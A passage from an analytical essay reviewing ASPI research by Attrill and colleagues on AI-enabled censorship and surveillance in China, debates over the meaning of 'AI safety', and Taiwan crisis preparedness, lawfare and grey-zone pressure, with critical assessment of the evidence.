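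Ryan and colleagues describe this as a pipeline from the camera to the prison cell. They show that each stage exists somewhere, with Shanghai closest to having them all, but they do not trace a suspect through the whole sequence. They are more careful in concluding that AI intensifies existing threats rather than creating a new type. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, so software can hardly make a guilty verdict more likely. It could have more effect on whom the police detain before trial and how long sentences are.

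### "With less effort"

ASPI gave The Washington Post early access to the report, and CNN interviewed Attrill for Yeung's article *China’s censorship and surveillance were already intense. AI is turbocharging those systems*, which quoted him as saying that AI lets the party "monitor more people, more closely, with less effort". He added that AI was now "the backbone" of a kind of authoritarian rule that reaches further into people's lives and tries to predict their behaviour.

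The claim about effort has good support if it means effort per case or per post. Anhui's figures fit it, though they come from the authorities themselves. The censorship tools that Tencent and Baidu sell to smaller companies also fit it, since software screens everything and people review the doubtful items.

China may be getting more censorship for each yuan while spending as much as before. Ryan and colleagues looked at 100 job advertisements from 2025 for content reviewers, which most often offered 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about US$420 to US$840). Employers wanted "political acumen" and expected reviewers to help improve the software as well. The report also cites an Open Technology Fund count of more than 3,000 firms supplying censorship staff that year.

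The claim that automated monitoring reaches more people is partly a forecast. A state laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing is building language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and its stated aims include monitoring public opinion in those languages. Commercial models handle these languages badly, so if the laboratory succeeds, automated monitoring would reach millions of people it now largely misses. The laboratory's website confirms its purpose but doesn't show that police use a finished product.

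The word "backbone" is fair for facial recognition, which made mass camera surveillance workable well before the period the report covers, but it is too strong for the newer systems. Ryan and colleagues themselves write that AI is improving the speed and scale of censorship "rather than transforming it outright", and that generative AI in city surveillance is at a fairly early stage.

CNN's outside expert, Xiao Qiang of the University of California, Berkeley, said that many of the government's intentions were "now becoming a reality". Yeung noted that other researchers had issued similar warnings and that big cities were trying things that poorer provinces could not. The Chinese authorities did not reply to CNN, but have previously said that ASPI had "no credibility" because it took money from US government agencies. That objection does not apply to the image test, because anyone with access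 to the models can repeat it.

### The meaning of "AI safety"

The day after the report came out, Attrill, Allen and Ryan drew on it in an article for The Strategist, *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025). (Their names appear on Open Forum's reprint, *‘AI safety’ also means protection from authoritarian abuse*.) They wrote that technology companies use "AI safety" for systems that reflect human values and protect people's well-being, for example by not encouraging self-harm. They thought this left out protection from governments. They wanted democracies to stop buying models with hidden political filters, make developers disclose such filters, protect researchers who test for them, and restrict exports of surveillance technology.

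Their description of the usual meaning is too narrow. The best evidence against it is their own report, in which Ryan and colleagues describe a US approach under President Biden that included civil-rights safeguards, and a European AI law built around fundamental rights. That law bans social scoring and limits live facial recognition by police, so it already restrains governments. The article also does not mention that many safety researchers worry about models escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon. The complaint is more accurate about how companies use the term, and about the United States since 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order.

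Ryan and colleagues also overstate the contrast with China when they write that China does not define safety as protecting users from harm or bias. The 31 risks in the Chinese standard include discrimination, privacy breaches and false information, alongside the larger group of political offences.

The Chinese standard itself contains a better argument for the proposal. Developers everywhere train models to refuse certain requests, often by having people rate the answers, and this technique works equally well for bomb recipes and questions about peaceful demonstrations. The test prompts that accompany the standard include a question about how to plan such a demonstration, which the makers class as a violation of socialist values. Training a model to pass a demanding safety test can therefore also make it better at censorship. Any definition based only on whether a model reliably follows its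 rules fails to account for this, because it ignores who wrote the rules.

The drawback of the wider definition is that "safety" would cover two different problems. One is a model that behaves in ways nobody intended, which engineers can work on. The other is a government using a model that works as intended to jail its critics. The remedies for that are courts, elections and export controls, and human rights law already has terms for the abuse. The specific proposals, especially disclosure of filters and legal protection for testers, would be worth having whatever they are called.

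### AI in the five-year plan

Attrill returned to the subject in March 2026, after China adopted its 15th five-year plan, in *China's plan to scale its way to AI dominance*, an article he co-wrote for The Strategist. He and his co-authors argued that the United States leads in the most advanced models, while China is betting on using AI across its whole economy. They compared this approach with China's in electric vehicles, where state support for rapid expansion helped Chinese companies overtake foreign rivals.

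The comparison works for adoption but is weaker for supply, because AI depends on advanced chips that China struggles to make. The authors acknowledge this, noting that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. They also quote an official forecast that AI-related industries will exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030. That target dates from 2017, as Ryan and colleagues had pointed out, so it does not indicate a new surge. Before the plan was adopted, Arcesati was more sceptical in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, seeing "a lot of hype" and no guarantee of success.

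Attrill and his co-authors concluded by warning Australia that China would export an approach to AI development with political control designed into it. The image test gives this some support. When an American company hosted Qwen, the model answered 98 per cent of questions in English but still refused many in Chinese. An Australian business that ran the model on its own servers would avoid the developer's external filters but keep any restrictions left by training, which its Chinese-speaking customers would notice most.

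## Research and commentary on Taiwan, 2025–2026

Attrill writes far more about Taiwan than about AI. Ten of the twelve latest articles on his author page at The Strategist are about Taiwan or a possible crisis over it. He also co-wrote two longer ASPI publications, a study of how Australians might react to such a crisis and a collection of essays on why Taiwan's present position is worth keeping.

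Taiwan has 23 million people and has had a separate government from mainland China since 1949. China claims the island as a province and has not ruled out taking it by force. When Australia recognised the government in Beijing in 1972, it "acknowledged" this claim without accepting it. Australia has had no formal relations with Taiwan since then, although trade between the two was worth A$33.6 billion in 2023.

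### Australian reactions to a crisis

The Department of Defence paid for the study through a 2024 grant to ASPI. Attrill's co-authors were Mark Harrison, who teaches Chinese studies at the University of Tasmania; Mei-fen Kuo of Macquarie University; John Fitzgerald, an emeritus professor at Swinburne University of Technology; and Marc Ablong, a senior fellow at ASPI. They wanted to predict how the public, companies and public bodies would respond to a crisis in the Taiwan Strait, the sea between Taiwan and China. By one estimate they cite, nearly 27 per cent of Australia's exports passed through it in 2022. (They give the value as 109 billion US dollars in one place and 109 billion Australian dollars in another.)

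Harrison and colleagues first used two commercial databases, Factiva for the press and Meltwater for social media, to follow Australian discussion of Taiwan from 2020 to 2024. Between September 2024 and February 2025 they held focus groups and interviews in six cities with people from business, government, the media, universities and community groups. They left "crisis" undefined to find out what people considered a crisis. In one question, however, they described China flying a large armed drone into Taiwan's airspace and Taiwanese forces shooting it down, then asked participants how their organisations would respond and who they would look to.

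Some people expected a crisis to have little effect on Australia, while others thought it would threaten the country's existence. Hardly any organisations had a plan for one. Large banks and insurers had modelled the effects on investments and supply chains, but state governments were waiting for the federal government to lead, and universities could not explain what a crisis would mean for them. Some companies said in confidence that they had received threats that their trade with China would suffer if they joined trade delegations to Taiwan.

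The interviews with Taiwanese and Chinese Australians produced the most original material, including fears that national opinion polls would probably miss. Taiwanese Australians in Brisbane felt fairly secure, but those in Sydney described being "under siege". Chinese Australians feared that if Australia joined a war, they would face racist attacks and even mass internment of the kind Australia used in both world wars.

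The sessions were confidential and unrecorded, which probably made people franker, but the findings are hard to weigh because the methodology appendix does not give the number of participants. When Harrison and colleagues write that a majority blamed Beijing for any future crisis, a reader can't tell whether that means 20 people or 200. They acknowledge that their volunteers probably knew more about Taiwan than most people do. That makes the finding on preparedness more convincing, since organisations with less interest in Taiwan are unlikely to be better prepared.

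The media research has a different weakness. Harrison and colleagues take the low count of the phrase "Taiwan Strait crisis" in Australian media as a sign that Australians rarely hear about the danger, but a journalist can write about a possible invasion for weeks without using that phrase. It appeared fewer than 100 times a year, apart from a brief spike in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan and China responded with live-fire drills. Their broader count of all mentions of Taiwan is a sounder basis for saying that coverage comes in bursts.

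They also looked at about 3,000 articles from Sydney Today, one of the outlets in Attrill's 2020 study of Chinese-language media. They found that it had no single editorial voice but tended to choose stories that would provoke both sides. The article with the most comments, more than 1,400, covered an official Chinese policy paper on Taiwan alongside Pelosi's visit. In their advice to government, they still warn of "pro-PRC editorial strategies" at the most influential platforms, though a commercial motive would explain the case study's findings at least as well.

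The study uses Lowy Institute polls to measure national opinion. In 2023, 80 per cent of Australians supported accepting Taiwanese refugees if China invaded Taiwan, 76 per cent supported sanctions, 64 per cent supported sending arms and 42 per cent supported sending military personnel. A year earlier, 51 per cent had supported using Australian forces if China invaded and the United States intervened. The questions differed, so the drop may not reflect a change in opinion. Some Australians may support sending forces only if the United States also intervenes.

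Harrison and colleagues want the Department of Defence to prepare its public messages before a crisis and run planning exercises with industry and state governments. They want the federal government to publish information in several languages, draw up an emergency economic plan, fund Taiwan studies at universities and count Taiwanese Australians separately in the census. Most of these measures would be useful whatever Australia decided to do in a war.

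Their advice on building a "social licence" for military activity is more questionable. They told participants that the project had no "need, should, must imperatives", but campaigning to win support for military operations, unlike telling people about the risks, assumes that Australia ought to take part.

### The case for the status quo

Attrill wrote three of the eleven signed essays in *Taiwan matters*. Harrison, Ablong and Joe Keary, a defence analyst at ASPI, wrote the rest.

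Keary and colleagues use "the status quo" to mean roughly that Taiwan governs itself, most countries do not recognise it as a state, and China does not control it. Their first argument for keeping it is the cost of a war. Keary cites estimates that a blockade could shrink the world economy by 5 per cent and that an invasion could cost US$10 trillion. But that cost also gives Taiwan's friends a reason to avoid fighting for it, so the case needs a second argument, that China would become more dangerous even if it took Taiwan without a war. Chinese submarines could enter the deep water of the Philippine Sea directly from Taiwanese ports, US allies would doubt American promises, and Japan and South Korea might seek nuclear weapons.

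Attrill's main contribution is an essay describing Taiwan as a "sponge", adapted from an April 2025 article. He argues that Taiwan absorbs Chinese military, diplomatic and political effort that Beijing would otherwise use elsewhere. In his view, as long as unification is Beijing's priority, it also has a reason to avoid a clash with Japan or the Philippines that could upset its plans. Annexation would remove that restraint and free those resources for use elsewhere.

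Attrill's evidence is mostly about the scale of China's pressure on Taiwan. Chinese military aircraft entered Taiwan's air defence identification zone, a buffer of airspace that Taiwan monitors, just over 1,700 times in 2022, more than 3,000 times in 2024 and 3,735 times in 2025. These figures show that China has increased its pressure on Taiwan, but they don't show that it is doing less elsewhere. In 2024 its coast guard was also ramming Philippine boats in the South China Sea, and ships and missiles bought for a war over Taiwan can also threaten other countries.

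In his own essay, Keary expects persistent unrest after an annexation and writes that governing a hostile society would take "enormous security resources". If he is right, Taiwan might keep absorbing Chinese power for years after a conquest, which is another objection to the sponge argument. The argument is stronger about geography, because a base on Taiwan would be useful to China's navy even if the occupation went badly.

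In his essay on democracy, Attrill argues that Beijing cares so much about Taiwan because a prosperous democracy with a mostly ethnic Chinese population contradicts the party's claim that democracy doesn't suit Chinese people. His argument depends on separating Chinese ethnicity from Chinese citizenship, since he rejects Beijing's use of shared ancestry as a claim to rule Taiwan.

His third essay is about Taiwan's nearly one million foreign residents, most of them from Southeast Asia. Many work in factories, on fishing boats or as carers, and could not afford a ticket out. Taiwan has no land border, so evacuating them would require planes or ships, and the Philippine foreign minister has admitted to having "only limited ships". In a 2023 simulation, Southeast Asian officials could not work out how to rescue their citizens until Singapore offered aircraft. This is the most practical of the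 three essays, because those governments could start planning now, whatever they think of Taiwan's status.

Harrison's argument doesn't fit comfortably with the collection's subtitle, *How the status quo underpins Indo-Pacific peace and prosperity*. He says the choice in a conflict would be between Taiwan's erasure from the international system and its recognition as a sovereign community, and neither is the status quo. He also criticises analysts who treat Taiwan only as an object of great-power competition. Attrill's sponge metaphor comes close to this, since it presents Taiwan as valuable partly because it draws pressure away from its neighbours.

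### Courts, temples and ships

In his 2026 articles, Attrill writes that China is already changing the status quo without a war. The articles draw on his newsletter, *State of the Strait*, and the database behind it.

In *An army of lawyers is advancing. Taiwan is the target* (The Strategist, 2026), Attrill and a co-author argued that China moved from legal threats to enforcement in 2025. Their main case is Puma Shen, a Taiwanese legislator who researches Chinese influence operations. In October 2025, police in the Chinese city of Chongqing announced a criminal investigation of Shen for "secession". The article cites the *Global Times*, a Chinese party newspaper, for the announcement. The investigation was the first of its kind against a sitting Taiwanese lawmaker, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing's New Approach to Taiwan*. China had already sanctioned a company owned by Shen's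 father in June 2025.

Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, which handles relations with China, reported 221 cases by late November 2025 of Taiwanese who had gone missing in China, been questioned in detention or had their movement restricted, up from 55 in all of 2024. (Taipei Times (2026) gave 221 as the full-year figure.) The fourfold rise is large, but the total mixes disappearances with milder restrictions. The article also does not break the cases down by alleged offence, and some could be ordinary criminal matters. The numbers alone do not support the claim that legal risk now attaches "to Taiwanese identity itself".

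According to Taipei Times, Attrill also thinks China could use similar methods to make Australians nervous about travelling there, although its police can't operate directly in Australia.

The Strategist's *Back to the old ways* covers the Chinese Communist Party's united front work. In 2024 the party's organisations concentrated on winning over young Taiwanese with exchanges, influencer trips and help for entrepreneurs. The database has 67 events of this kind for 2024 and 33 for 2025. The largest category in 2025 was events about shared Chinese culture, such as temple exchanges and forums on common ancestry.

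The article's explanation is that courting young people failed because they are the most likely to identify as only Taiwanese. That is plausible, but the article also notes that temple exchanges attract much less scrutiny than influencer trips. Organisers may have changed their methods to avoid attention, or they may have stopped publicising the trips, and the database covers only publicly known events. It also doesn't measure whether the events changed anyone's mind. ASPI offers full access to organisations that discuss co-funding the database, so most readers can't check how its staff classified the events.

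Attrill's solo article for The Strategist, *China's grey-zone fleet is eroding Taiwan's control at sea* (2026), covers ships used for grey-zone activity, which is pressure short of open armed conflict. The fleet he describes includes coast guard ships, maritime militia fishing boats, sand dredgers and cargo ships with obscure owners. When one of these ships damages something, Beijing can call it an accident or a private matter.

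His example is the Hong Tai 58, a cargo ship that Taiwanese authorities detained in 2025. They later prosecuted its captain for intentionally damaging an undersea cable between Taiwan and the Penghu islands. Attrill links to a Reuters report on a Chinese investigation, which found that Taiwanese smugglers controlled the ship, but his article doesn't mention that finding. Although Beijing has an obvious reason to blame smugglers, readers should know that it did. Proving that the captain intended the damage would not show that the Chinese state was behind it.

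The evidence on fishing boats is also thinner than the word "fleet" suggests. Attrill links to *Signals in the Swarm*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that used tracking data to find suspicious vessels near Taiwan. The study narrowed 12,000 vessels to 315 Chinese fishing boats and flagged 128 of those as likely grey-zone actors. At the end of 2024, there was still little public reporting of maritime militia around Taiwan, although the militia was well known in the South China Sea.

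Attrill's claims about China's coast guard are easier to support, because there is no doubt about who directs it. According to Taiwan's defence ministry, Chinese coast guard ships appeared near Taiwan at a steadier rate in 2025 than in 2024, when their numbers spiked more sharply. Attrill infers that China is increasingly focused on blockade, quarantine and subversion, rather than on invasion alone. He recommends combining satellite images, radar and ships' tracking signals to identify suspicious vessels and help clear innocent ones.

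### A different reading from the Lowy Institute

A Lowy Institute account gives more weight to Taiwan's party politics. The Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing regards as separatist, won a third consecutive presidential term in 2024. Beijing therefore works with the opposition Kuomintang (KMT), which favours closer ties with China, to keep some influence in Taiwan and signal that it would prefer a change of leadership.

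Attrill also discusses the KMT, and in the spring of 2026 he described its meetings with the Communist Party as routine. The two accounts differ more over how clearly outsiders can read Beijing's plans than over the KMT. According to the Lowy article, China's "dual-track approach" makes its intentions harder to interpret, whereas Attrill sees "a deliberate strategy" in the incidents at sea. If the Lowy article is right, Beijing also has a reason to be patient, because a blockade would probably ruin the KMT's chances with voters.

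Taiwan's next presidential election, due in January 2028, may help show which explanation is right. If the KMT won and the coast guard patrols and detentions then declined, the pressure would look like a response to the party in power. If they continued at the same rate under a KMT president, Attrill's account of a steady campaign for control would look stronger.
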